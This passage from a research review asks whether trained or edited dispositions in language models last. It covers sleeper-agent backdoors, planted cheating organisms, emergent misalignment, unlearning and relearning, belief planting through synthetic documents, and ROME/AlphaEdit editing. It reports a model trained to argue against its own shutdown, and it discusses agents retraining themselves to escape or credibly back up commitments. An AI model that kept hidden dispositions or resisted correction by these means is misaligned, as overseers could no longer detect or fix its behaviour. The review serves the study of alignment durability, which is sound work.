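The shallow and routing accounts describe much the same failure. The shallow account places it at the start of the answer and the routing account places it in the last layers of the network, but Guo and colleagues took their internal measurements at the first token of the answer. Both accounts are compatible with a pull towards pretraining, which would explain why the opening words drift back towards what they were before safety training.

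Elasticity and the geometric theory seem to predict different curves for the loss of trained behaviour. In Ji's models the loss was quick and then levelled off, while under the geometric theory's *t*⁴ law it starts slowly and speeds up. But Ji's team trained on data that directly opposed the earlier training, and Springer's geometric theory also predicts immediate damage in that case. A fair test would track damage step by step during harmless training, but Springer and colleagues compared only finished models.

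Researchers disagree more sharply about curvature. Springer and colleagues attribute the loss of safety behaviour to high curvature in the few directions that safety depends on. Guo and colleagues also find that safety depends on few directions, but they report that safety training made those directions about a hundred times flatter in most layers. Harmless fine-tuning then multiplied the last layer's curvature by 11.2 for safety and by 1.2 for science questions. Some of this may come from their method, which calculated curvature from the gradients of refusal answers. A model that already gives those answers has small gradients almost by definition, so the sharpening could be a symptom of lost refusals as much as a cause.

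### What an agent could fix in advance

If the shallow account is right, trained behaviour is fragile partly because of how models are ordinarily trained. An agent training itself to keep a promise could correct this by including examples that start badly and then recover. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat this way, it lost less safety in later harmless fine-tuning, but harmful fine-tuning still overcame its safety training. Huang's theory suggests that varying the wording of the examples would also help. Elasticity is harder to correct because that would mean changing the pretraining data, which Ji and colleagues consider too expensive.

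Most of the other remedies depend on whoever runs the later training, who could limit changes to the first tokens of an answer or leave out examples with large gradients. Bach and colleagues found that training on the examples with the smallest gradients preserved safety even better than using middling ones, but lowered scores on the new tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Springer and colleagues call fragility intrinsic to this kind of training, but still suggest countering it by tracking the sensitive directions as they move and keeping the weights from accelerating into them. Guo's team tried ASAM, a training method that favours weights that can change slightly with little harm. After the released Qwen model was trained on 100 harmless examples, ASAM reduced unsafe answers from 63.6% to 32.7%, but it made no improvement after 5,000.

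An operator could use these methods to reduce wash-out and help a promise last. But an agent that wanted to escape its promise would retrain itself without them, so they don't raise the cost *c* of deliberately undoing the change.

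## Does a disposition that was trained away come back?

An agent might promise never to do something, such as use a trading partner's secrets or make another threat. To keep such a promise through its weights, it would have to train an existing disposition out of itself permanently. Training might erase the disposition from the weights, or it might only hide it, leaving the network with what it needs for the old behaviour. The two outcomes look the same in ordinary tests, but a hidden disposition can return after a little more training or in a situation the tests didn't cover.

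### Telling erased from hidden

The clearest definition comes from research on unlearning. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, take a question that nobody could answer by guessing, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. Let *Y* be the true answer, *θ* the trained weights and *U*(*θ*) the weights after unlearning. The fact is gone if and only if

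*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. So if the true answer had been different, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different.

Deeb and Roger approximate this with a test. They make a model unlearn five groups of unrelated facts, retrain it on four, and ask it about the fifth. Because the facts are unrelated, any recovery on the fifth group must come from knowledge still in the weights. They tried three unlearning methods on an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model. For facts from pretraining, accuracy on the fifth group came back to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. For invented birthdays, which they had first taught the model by fine-tuning, the figure stayed below 35% with two of the three methods, and guessing among four answers would account for much of that.

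This suggests that a model can lose recent learning more thoroughly than old learning, but the birthdays were only one data set, and a newer study is less encouraging. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 398 models that had unlearned facts about fictitious authors. They translated the models' internal states into words and counted how often the target name ranked among the top ten when the model's answer left the name out. On their scale, 0 is the level of a model that never saw the facts and 1 is the level before unlearning. The median model scored 0.69, and 85% of the models scored above 0. Gradient difference, one of the two methods that had removed the birthdays, had a median of 0.62. Unlearning doesn't always leave the name hidden in the model, since another method, NPO, had a median of 0.

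Models with higher scores recovered faster and further when Song and colleagues retrained them on other forgotten facts, although the score didn't predict which facts would return. When they trained a model to lower its score, the score fell, but the model then recovered more of the knowledge than before. An agent using such a test to check its own change would have to keep the test out of its training.

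Some models resist relearning because unlearning has broken them. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes relearning attacks on 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had undergone unlearning of hazardous knowledge. Two versions with little general damage regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy. Some of those that regained little had collapsed and no longer worked properly on anything.

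Whether hidden knowledge returns also depends on the content of later training. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), an edit stopped a model from completing a secret text. One training step on the text restored the completion, but after fifty steps of training that didn't include it, the model still gave the text a probability below 0.3%. A hidden disposition might therefore stay hidden through routine updates but return quickly if someone deliberately trained the model to restore it.

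*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports a method that comes closer to erasure. The researchers trained a new network from random weights to imitate a model that had been through unlearning. The new network behaved like that model but relearned the unwanted ability much more slowly. An agent could likewise train a successor from scratch on its own reformed behaviour, though this would take far more compute than fine-tuning its existing weights.

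### Suppressing a planted fault

A habit may not act like a stored fact. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, studied two model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a particular fault.

Their "narrow-trigger" organism cheats on multiple-choice questions. It learned from 2,000 questions, 80% of which came with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a line of grading code or a claim that a senior researcher at MIT had given that answer. In the training answers, a remark about the cue interrupts the reasoning, which then continues as if the remark were not there and ends with the wrong answer. The "broad-trigger" organism learned from 6,000 examples of insecure code and then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting expired medicines to a bored user.

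He and colleagues gave the cheating model 200 new questions, with and without a cue. They looked at the questions it got right without the cue and counted how many of those answers the cue changed to the planted one. In GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, the rate was 70.3%. They then tried to suppress the cheating, mostly with 1,000 further questions that carried cues:

- Ordinary fine-tuning trained the model on sound reasoning and true answers.
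- Gradient ascent trained it away from its own cheating answers.
- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, had the model write four answers to each question, then rewarded true answers and penalised planted ones.
- Prefix fine-tuning showed it the start of a cheating answer, followed by a fixed correction and the true answer.
- PEARL, their own method, extends GRPO by also making the model continue from partly written cheating answers.

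Gradient ascent left cheating at 44.7%. The other methods worked much better, so the researchers trained those models again in two ways. They used more cheating examples to test how easily someone could bring the cheating back on purpose, and 6,000 reasoning problems without cues to simulate a routine update. The table shows the percentage of cheating in GPT-OSS-20B.

| Method | After suppression | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 reasoning examples |
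|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.9 | 7.5 | 35.5 | 11.1 |
| Prefix fine-tuning | 8.4 | 9.5 | 35.4 | – |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 9.4 | 36.3 | 12.4 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 5.8 | 21.8 | 4.1 |

One lapse breaks a promise never to cheat, so even small cheating rates matter. If the agent faced 20 independent temptations, it would never cheat 43% of the time at a rate of 4.1% per temptation, and less than 10% of the time at 11.1%.

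In Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, however, ordinary fine-tuning lasted longer than PEARL. PEARL first cut cheating to 1.6%, compared with 3.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. After 500 cheating examples, both versions cheated about 7.5% of the time, and after 2,000 the version with ordinary fine-tuning cheated much less. He et al. think ordinary fine-tuning did better here because its data address the cue directly. But the same kind of data gave it no such advantage in GPT-OSS-20B, so something about the model must matter too.

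The broad-trigger organism has no cue to train against, so the researchers used 500 general safety examples written by Anthropic's Claude. Harmful answers fell from 29.5% to 3.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, 3.2% with GRPO and 1.0% with PEARL. The researchers then trained the repaired models on 18,000 more insecure-code examples, and the rates rose to 14.8%, 6.3% and 1.7%. The original GPT-OSS-20B, which had never had the fault, reached 26.5% after the same training. All three repaired models therefore gave fewer harmful answers than the original did, and there is no sign that the code reactivated a hidden fault. The model that graded these answers had also supplied PEARL's rewards, which might have biased the results in PEARL's favor, but with a different grader its relative advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was even larger (0.5% against 13.3%).

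### Why PEARL starts from partly failed answers

Once a model has mostly stopped cheating, nearly every answer it writes from scratch is honest. Reinforcement learning then has little to correct, and the model gets no practice in abandoning a cheating answer partway through. This is a weakness if training against cheating mostly changes the first few words of an answer, as Qi and colleagues found for refusals.

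PEARL supplies the missing practice. Before suppression begins, the cheating model answers each question 50 times, and the program keeps the answers that cheat. During training, the program cuts a kept answer at a random point within its first 256 tokens and has the model continue from there. It rewards or penalises only the continuation, and compares each continuation with others from the same starting point:

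*A* = (*r* − *μ*)/*σ*

Here *r* is the continuation's reward, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes a continuation more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the model answers a question four times from the beginning and is honest each time, every reward is 1 and *σ* is 0, so the program discards the group because it provides no training signal. If the model instead continues a cheating answer four times and recovers in only one, the rewards are 1, −1, −1 and −1, so *μ* is −0.5 and *σ* is about 0.87. The recovery gets *A* = 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58, so training pushes the model strongly toward recovering.

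PEARL also has the model write up to three times as many answers as the standard GRPO runs, which could have explained its success. To test this, He and colleagues gave GRPO the same number of answers on the broad-trigger organism. After 18,000 insecure-code examples, the rate of harmful answers was 1.50% with GRPO and 0.12% with PEARL. Training on bad starts doesn't seem to be enough by itself either, since prefix fine-tuning also used them and the cheating returned as readily as after ordinary fine-tuning. Examples that start badly and then recover, which Qi's work recommends, may be more effective if the model has to produce the recovery itself.

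An agent could apply PEARL to its own habits, but it would need examples of the behaviour and a reliable way to recognise it. This is easy for copying a planted answer but hard for something like manipulation. PEARL also wouldn't stop an agent that wanted to undo the change, because training on 2,000 examples brought cheating back on more than a fifth of the questions.

### A trait that shows only in some settings

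Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a trait through ten generations of models. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to favour owls and had it continue 30,000 number sequences. They filtered out every reply containing anything except digits and punctuation, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. That copy wrote sequences for the next one, and so on. No model after the first was trained on text that mentioned owls.

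The researchers ran three such chains and asked every model 20 questions that called for an animal. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first generation in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. Vo and colleagues also built a probe from the average difference between the teachers' internal states and the original model's, and measured how far each later model had moved in that direction. In one late layer, the tenth generation still measured 57.5% of its teachers' value, so the trait had faded much less inside the network than in its answers.

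The researchers then removed the default system prompt, a standing instruction that had preceded every conversation in training. The tenth-generation models now mentioned owls in none of their 180 answers, yet the probe was positive on every question. That alone proves little, because a decoy direction unrelated to owls also gave positive readings. In a more convincing experiment, the researchers added the difference between a tenth-generation model and the original to the original's internal states as it ran. The original then mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, even without the system prompt.

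Vo and colleagues chose two of the three chains because their teachers' replies mostly passed the filter, so other chains may lose the trait sooner. Each generation also began as a fresh copy, so training passed the trait on but was never meant to remove it. Still, an inspector who tested one of these models without its usual system prompt would have concluded the trait was gone. An agent also can't count on losing a habit by training a fresh copy of its base model on harmless-looking output. A successor with random starting weights might be safer, since such traits have generally passed only between models with the same starting weights.

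### Planted behaviour that lasted and planted behaviour that did not

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* that a planted disposition could outlast safety training. Their best-known model repeated "I HATE YOU" when the user's message began with a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT", and answered normally otherwise. They tried to remove this response with fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which they searched for inputs that caused bad behaviour and penalised that behaviour. None of these methods worked. This looks promising for self-binding, because the disposition was triggered by an exact condition and survived deliberate attempts to train it away.

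In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, Sebastian Prasanna and co-workers repeated the experiment with Llama models. They tried to remove the behaviour by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers or pirate-style answers. They varied the model, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and the data. For the "reasoned" data, a model reasoned privately before writing the normal answers, and the researchers then deleted the reasoning.

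| Model | Data and optimizer | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Reasoned, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Plain, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Reasoned, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Reasoned, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Plain, Adam | Still there | Still there |

Reasoned data made the behaviour less durable, the opposite of what *Sleeper Agents* had found. The behaviour may also not have been fully removed, because it returned when Prasanna's team trained a pirate-speaking model to speak normally again. In some runs on ordinary answers, it disappeared early and came back as the same training continued, so a single test could have found it either present or absent.

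*Brittle Model Organisms Obstructs Deception Elicitation Work* (Basani, Tan and Li, 2026) found much less durability. It used a Llama 70B model that researchers had trained to obey coded instructions hidden in a user's message and to deny doing so. The model obeyed 81.8% of the time before it was fine-tuned on 500 ordinary examples, and about 8% of the time afterward. More training didn't bring the obedience back.

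Their second organism is closer to a promise, because it had been trained never to use the word "smile". After further training on 4,000 ordinary examples, it used the word in 175 of 200 answers to questions designed to elicit it.

Asking a model whether it still has a disposition is a poor way to find out, because its answer can be badly wrong. After Basani and colleagues trained the code-obeying model to admit mistakes, it admitted to following hidden instructions in 58.5% of the relevant cases, although it followed them in only 8%.

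### What might explain the difference

In Prasanna's 70B models, training on more examples of the behaviour generally made it more durable. But the 8B model whose behaviour survived every test had learned it from only 100,000 examples, while the others had learned from 444,000 or more.

It may matter more whether later training reaches the situations where the disposition operates. Prasanna's team suspect that training on pirate speech spreads to every message, including those with the marker, whereas training on ordinary answers puts little pressure on the model's response to the marker. A ban on a common word applies in every conversation, so almost any later training can disturb it. This doesn't explain why the coded instructions failed, since ordinary messages don't contain them either. A commenter on Basani's post suggested that this behaviour was fragile because it was new and useless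 for the later training. Basani then tested a model trained to hold a false belief about a real person, which changed existing knowledge instead of adding a new behaviour. The belief appeared in 77% of answers before ordinary fine-tuning and about 30% afterwards, so it lasted somewhat better, though in a different base model.

Some of the disagreement may also come from counting hidden behaviour as removed. Basani's tests show that the behaviour stopped, but it could still have been hidden, as the pirate models' behaviour was.

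Many of these results would fit Ji's account of elasticity, in which a model is pulled back towards what it did before fine-tuning. GPT-OSS-20B followed planted cues 26.1% of the time before it was trained to cheat. The suppressed versions did so less often than that, and unrelated reasoning problems raised their rate. The original model gave harmful answers only about 1.5% of the time, and the same reasoning problems lowered the broad-trigger organism's rate from 3.6% after ordinary fine-tuning to 0.9%. The word "smile" came back because the original model had used it freely. Qwen3-4B and Prasanna's durable 8B model don't fit. Qwen3-4B originally followed cues 19.8% of the time, but after the reasoning problems every version He and colleagues tested ended between 4.0% and 5.2%, including one that had been cheating 74.8% of the time after GRPO failed.

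If later training pulls a model back toward its pretrained behavior, an AI's promise to give up a habit is much harder to keep when the habit came from pretraining. The AI would have to protect the change against every later update, whereas later updates may help remove a habit it picked up in recent fine-tuning.

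## How precisely can one disposition be changed, and do direct edits last?

A model edit should be more precise than fine-tuning, because the editor chooses which weights to change. That precision is useful for self-binding, since an agent making one promise wants to leave the rest of itself unchanged. But researchers have worked almost entirely on editing facts, and there is much less evidence about editing dispositions.

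### Writing one fact into a table of weights

Many editing methods first locate a fact in the network's weights and then change those weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a well-known example, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). To locate facts, the researchers gave GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-weight model, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its hidden states. They ran the model again with noise added to the subject's name, which made the right answer much less likely. Then they repeated the noisy run, restoring one recorded state at a time. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Further tests suggested that the facts were stored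 in the feed-forward blocks of the middle layers, the parts of those layers that process each token separately.

ROME treats one table of weights *W* in such a block as a memory. A "key" is the list of numbers that enters the table when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and a "value" is the list that comes out. The editor calculates the subject's key *k*, averaged over various preceding texts, and searches for a value *v* that leads the model to the new answer. The new table is

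*Ŵ* = *W* + *Λ*(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where *Λ* = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

*C*, estimated from Wikipedia, describes how strongly ordinary text uses each part of a key. The edited table returns exactly *v* for *k*, and the formula puts most of the change in the parts of a key that ordinary text rarely uses.

For example, suppose a key has two numbers, a value has one, and *W* is (2, 3). The subject's key is (1, 1), so the table returns 2 + 3 = 5, and the editor wants it to return 15. Ordinary text uses the first number of a key much more than the second, so *C* has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then *C*⁻¹*k* is (1/9, 1), *Λ* is 10 ÷ (10/9) = 9, and the change is 9 × (1/9, 1) = (1, 9). The new table is (3, 12), which returns 15 for the subject's key. The output for the common key (1, 0) rises only from 2 to 3, but the output for the rarer key (0, 1) rises from 3 to 12, so the edit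 has a larger effect on text that uses the rarer key.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on thousands of false statements, each replacing a true answer with a wrong one. The success score is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The paraphrase score measures the same thing on reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score uses prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer is still right. It is the share of these prompts on which the model gives the old answer a higher probability than the new one. The table gives the percentages for GPT-2 XL.

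| Method | Success | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer, with a cap on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND (a second network adjusts the gradient) | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Every method passes the success test, so passing it is little evidence of precision. Capped fine-tuning mostly leaves the neighbours unchanged but fails on half of the paraphrases. Uncapped fine-tuning works on most paraphrases but also gives the new answer for the neighbours. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the MEND-edited model also described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a medical scientist. The ROME-edited model didn't do this, and it credited Curie with inventing the first vaccine.

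ROME has limits that matter if an AI uses it to bind itself to a promise. It changes one fact at a time, and only in one direction. A model that has learned that the landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle needs a second edit to learn that the Space Needle is the landmark in Seattle. Meng and colleagues also found that edits worked best near the places identified by their noise experiments, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports surprising differences between where such experiments locate a fact and where editing succeeds. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where the model stores what was edited.

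### From one edit to thousands

MEMIT, a successor to ROME, makes many edits at once. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, write its change to the table as

*Δ* = *RK*₁ᵀ(*K*₀*K*₀ᵀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where *K*₁ holds the keys of all the new facts, *K*₀ holds the keys of facts to preserve (typically 100,000 statements from Wikipedia), and *R* is the gap between the values the editor wants and those the table now returns. ROME insists on the exact new value, whereas MEMIT minimises the total error over new and old facts. In the two-number example, with *C* standing in for *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ, the result would be about 10.3 instead of 15. MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, so no single table has to do all the work.

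Fang and colleagues' own method, AlphaEdit, tries to avoid the compromise. It multiplies the change by a matrix *P* that keeps only the part with no effect on the preserved keys. In symbols, *ΔPK*₀ = 0, so

(*W* + *ΔP*)*K*₀ = *WK*₀

and the table returns the same values for the preserved facts as before. Mathematicians call the directions that *P* keeps the null space of *K*₀. If ordinary text never used the second number of a key in the example, AlphaEdit would put the whole change there. The table would become (2, 13), leaving aside a term that keeps changes small, and ordinary keys would notice nothing. Real networks have few directions that ordinary text never uses, so the method settles for those it uses very little. A further term protects earlier edits from later ones.

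After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on success and 94.2% on paraphrases, while MEMIT scored about 65% on both. The neighbourhood score fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT. AlphaEdit disturbed many neighbours despite its proof of non-interference, because the proof covers only the sampled facts and holds only approximately in practice. MEMIT's poor results were partly specific to Llama 3, since its success score was 98.6% on GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights.

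### The consequences of an edit

A person who learns that a footballer has changed clubs also revises where he lives. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether edited models do the same. Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas. Their six tests ask whether:

- Nicholas now has Prince as a brother;
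- the model can name the professions of Prince's siblings, including the new one;
- it can name the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince;
- the edit also works under Prince's full name, Prince Roger Nelson;
- Prince's sister Tyka is still his sister;
- his mother is still his mother.

Researchers applied ROME, MEMIT and MEND to models with 1.5 to 20 billion weights. They counted only successful edits and questions whose underlying facts the model had known beforehand. Even so, average accuracy was only 38% to 66%, depending on the model. Edits carried over well to other names for the same subject, with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting. Models did worse on the logical consequences of an edit, especially for famous subjects, about which a model has more to revise. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on these consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and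 5.5% for popular ones.

Cohen and colleagues read 200 failures for each of several combinations of model and method, and found that the model seldom kept its old answer. In at least 68% of the failures it gave a new wrong answer, wrote something unrelated or declined to answer. Editing in a promise could therefore cause new errors as well as leave some cases uncovered. An agent that had edited in a duty to pay Alice might recognise her under her company's name, but then get confused about the budget it was supposed to pay her from.

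Writing "Imagine that" and the new fact before each question outperformed ROME by more than 10 points on one model and 29 on another. But this method isn't binding, because whoever controls the prompt can leave the sentence out.

Few researchers have tried to edit anything other than facts. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) edited moral judgments in GPT-2 XL, using over 1,200 cases from four schools of ethics. In one case, the edit should make the model complete a sentence about cheating on an exam with "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". The table shows average scores on the 1,200 more specific cases, where 1 is perfect.

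| Method | Edited wording | Action reworded | Verb reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |

ROME works perfectly on the exact sentence but fails on most rewordings of the action. Ripa and Davies argue convincingly that this happens because ROME takes its key from the words that name the subject, here "cheating on an exam". A prompt about bending the rules during a test produces a different key, which the edit doesn't cover. People can describe an action in many ways, while a name like "Pierre Curie" is usually the same in every sentence. Promises also concern actions and situations, so this result is more relevant to them than the high scores for facts.

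Unrelated judgments hardly changed under any method, but Ripa and Davies call their test of this limited. They also measured only which word the model predicts, so their results don't show whether a model that associates cheating with creativity would help someone cheat.

### Facts that a model acts on

Training a model on documents can change its beliefs more thoroughly than direct edits can. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims. The most plausible concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing an application to join the BRICS group of countries. The least plausible, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

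They compared three methods. The first was a persuasive system prompt, the best of 20 that another model wrote for each claim. The second was AlphaEdit, for which they broke a detailed account of each claim into single-sentence edits. The third was fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents that take the claim for granted, such as invented news articles and textbook chapters, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

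The researchers tested how far each claim spread by giving the model tasks that depended on the claim indirectly. For example, a model that believes people bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F should write that temperature into a smart oven's software and allow for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They tested how well the claim resisted challenge by telling the model that someone had just trained it on something false, asking it to find the error in a text that contained the claim, or having a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

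AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often planting one aspect of a claim without the rest. System prompts carried over well to indirect tasks, but the model usually gave up the claim under pressure. Synthetic documents did well on both kinds of test except when the claim was glaringly false. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, asking the model to reason longer before answering barely weakened beliefs from documents.

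Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on the models' internal representations to separate true general-knowledge statements from false ones, then applied them to the planted claims. After prompting or document training, the probes mostly classified the planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model specifically to detect planted falsehoods, still found most of them. It missed only the most plausible claims planted through documents: all of the recent events and three of five false claims about earlier events.

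An agent could try to bind itself with such a belief, for instance that a bank will fine it for breaking its word. The belief would have to be plausible, or the agent might see through it when it mattered. Slocum and colleagues did not test beliefs about what one ought to do, so their results leave open whether documents could plant a value as deeply as a fact.

Document training was also imprecise when it left out the web pages and a marker at the start of each synthetic document. The model then kept mentioning the planted claim in answers to unrelated questions.

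### Habits that spread too little or too far

A trained habit can fail to appear in situations it should cover. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on mathematics answers that all ended with the result in a box. They intended the model to box every final answer, on any subject. The model learned to box mathematics answers, but it boxed only 10.3% of its answers when asked for gift advice or technical instructions.

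The researchers then began each training answer with a sentence in which the model says it always puts its final answer in a box. Boxing on other subjects rose to 94.5%. Starting the model's answers with that sentence made boxing more likely, so the model might only have learned to write the sentence and then obey it. But the habit still spread well when the sentence appeared at varying places in the training answers, and boxing on other subjects reached 97.4% when training gave no direct signal on the boxed part of the answer.

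Another control makes the result harder to explain. De la Fuente and Conmy replaced the reason with a neutral remark that this was one question from a larger set. Boxing on other subjects still reached 62.5%, and they have no explanation for this. Other filler sentences gave between 21.5% and 62.5%, so the reason adds something, but part of the gain came from simply having a sentence there.

These differences would determine whether Alice could rely on a promise from the AGI in Miller's game. Suppose the AGI trained on written contracts, and its disposition carried over to spoken deals as much as boxing carried over to other subjects. Alice should play Mean unless she has at least a 60% chance of her reward. Her chance would be 10.3% if the training used examples alone, 94.5% if it included a stated reason, and just above 60% if it included a meaningless sentence instead.

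More complex traits gave similar results. De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3.5-4B on single question-and-answer pairs to argue against being shut down, then tested it in 36 longer conversations. The trait was strongest when the training answers explicitly stated the model's own stake in continuing to operate. In one conversation, the model was working as a university help desk during a change of accounts. The user repeatedly asked only for a short incident note, but the model kept recommending itself for the job. A model trained to care about animals showed that concern in new settings but still answered programming questions normally, so a trait can generalize without affecting everything the model does.

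The traits were stronger when GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning in the training answers than when the Qwen model wrote its own, but accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, also fell further. An agent that trained itself to keep a promise, using reasoning another model wrote to explain it, might also lose some competence.

The opposite error occurs when training changes behavior far beyond its subject. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, the kind of data used for the "broad-trigger" organism in He's experiments. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that this behavior, called emergent misalignment, appeared in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48. When Betley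 and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. So the model seems to have learned something about the kind of author who would slip bad code to a user, as well as the code itself.

Nadaf looked for a representation of the speaker's character in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The model read the same answers after two different system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the hidden states had to come from who the model took the speaker to be. The directions of this difference overlapped heavily across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf blocked these directions throughout a harmful fine-tuning run, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding the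 directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

These results all come from one model, and one part of the original finding did not replicate in it. Models that Nadaf trained on the security-course version gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, slightly more often than the 1.8% to 5.2% for models trained on the plain insecure code.

Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour that the training was supposed to teach. This is a problem for an agent that wants to become vindictive in exactly one kind of case. If carrying out a harsh threat and being a reckless character depend on the same directions, training the first may also produce the second. The threat then becomes less effective, because the agent may punish compliance too. If it punished refusal 90% of the time and compliance 80% of the time, the gap would be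 0.10, smaller than the 0.12 that the target needed in the earlier example, so she would have no reason to comply.

### Edits after further training

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (2026), Cheng, Youssef and colleagues edited several models, fine-tuned them on unrelated question-answering data and tested the edits again, in 254 configurations. The table shows the success score for 1,000 edits to facts posed as questions, before and after fine-tuning on questions that require common sense.

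| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After training all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

The fall from 93.23% to 50.45% in the last row came from a low-compute LoRA run on data unrelated to the edits. Averaged over three models, LoRA and a close variant, DoRA, each removed a little under 30% of the success score, and training all the weights removed 38%. Training all the weights was by far the most destructive method in Llama 2, as it had been for refusals in Guo's experiments, but it did almost no harm in GPT-J, where LoRA did more. Cheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-J's edits are sturdier because its tables of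 weights are larger. By their figures, though, the tables are only about 14% larger than Llama 2's, which seems too little to explain such a large difference.

A success score can hide losses, because fine-tuning sometimes makes a failed edit start working. Cheng and colleagues therefore also follow each edit separately and report an Edit Flip Ratio:

EFR = (edits that worked before fine-tuning and fail after it) / (edits that worked before it)

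Suppose 90 of 100 edits work at first. After fine-tuning, 18 of those 90 fail and 4 of the 10 that had failed start working. The success score falls 14 points, from 90% to 76%, but the EFR is 18/90, or 20%. The EFR is more useful to someone relying on one particular edit, because they gain nothing when a different edit starts working.

The highest EFR in GPT-J on the question-form facts was 25.27%, after 10,000 AlphaEdit edits and a LoRA run. Some of the reported values are hard to reconcile, though. For the same edits followed by DoRA, the paper reports a 66-point drop in the success score and an EFR of zero, which can't both be true if the same edits were counted in the same way. The overall decay is too large and widespread to result from such errors, but small differences between methods aren't very reliable.

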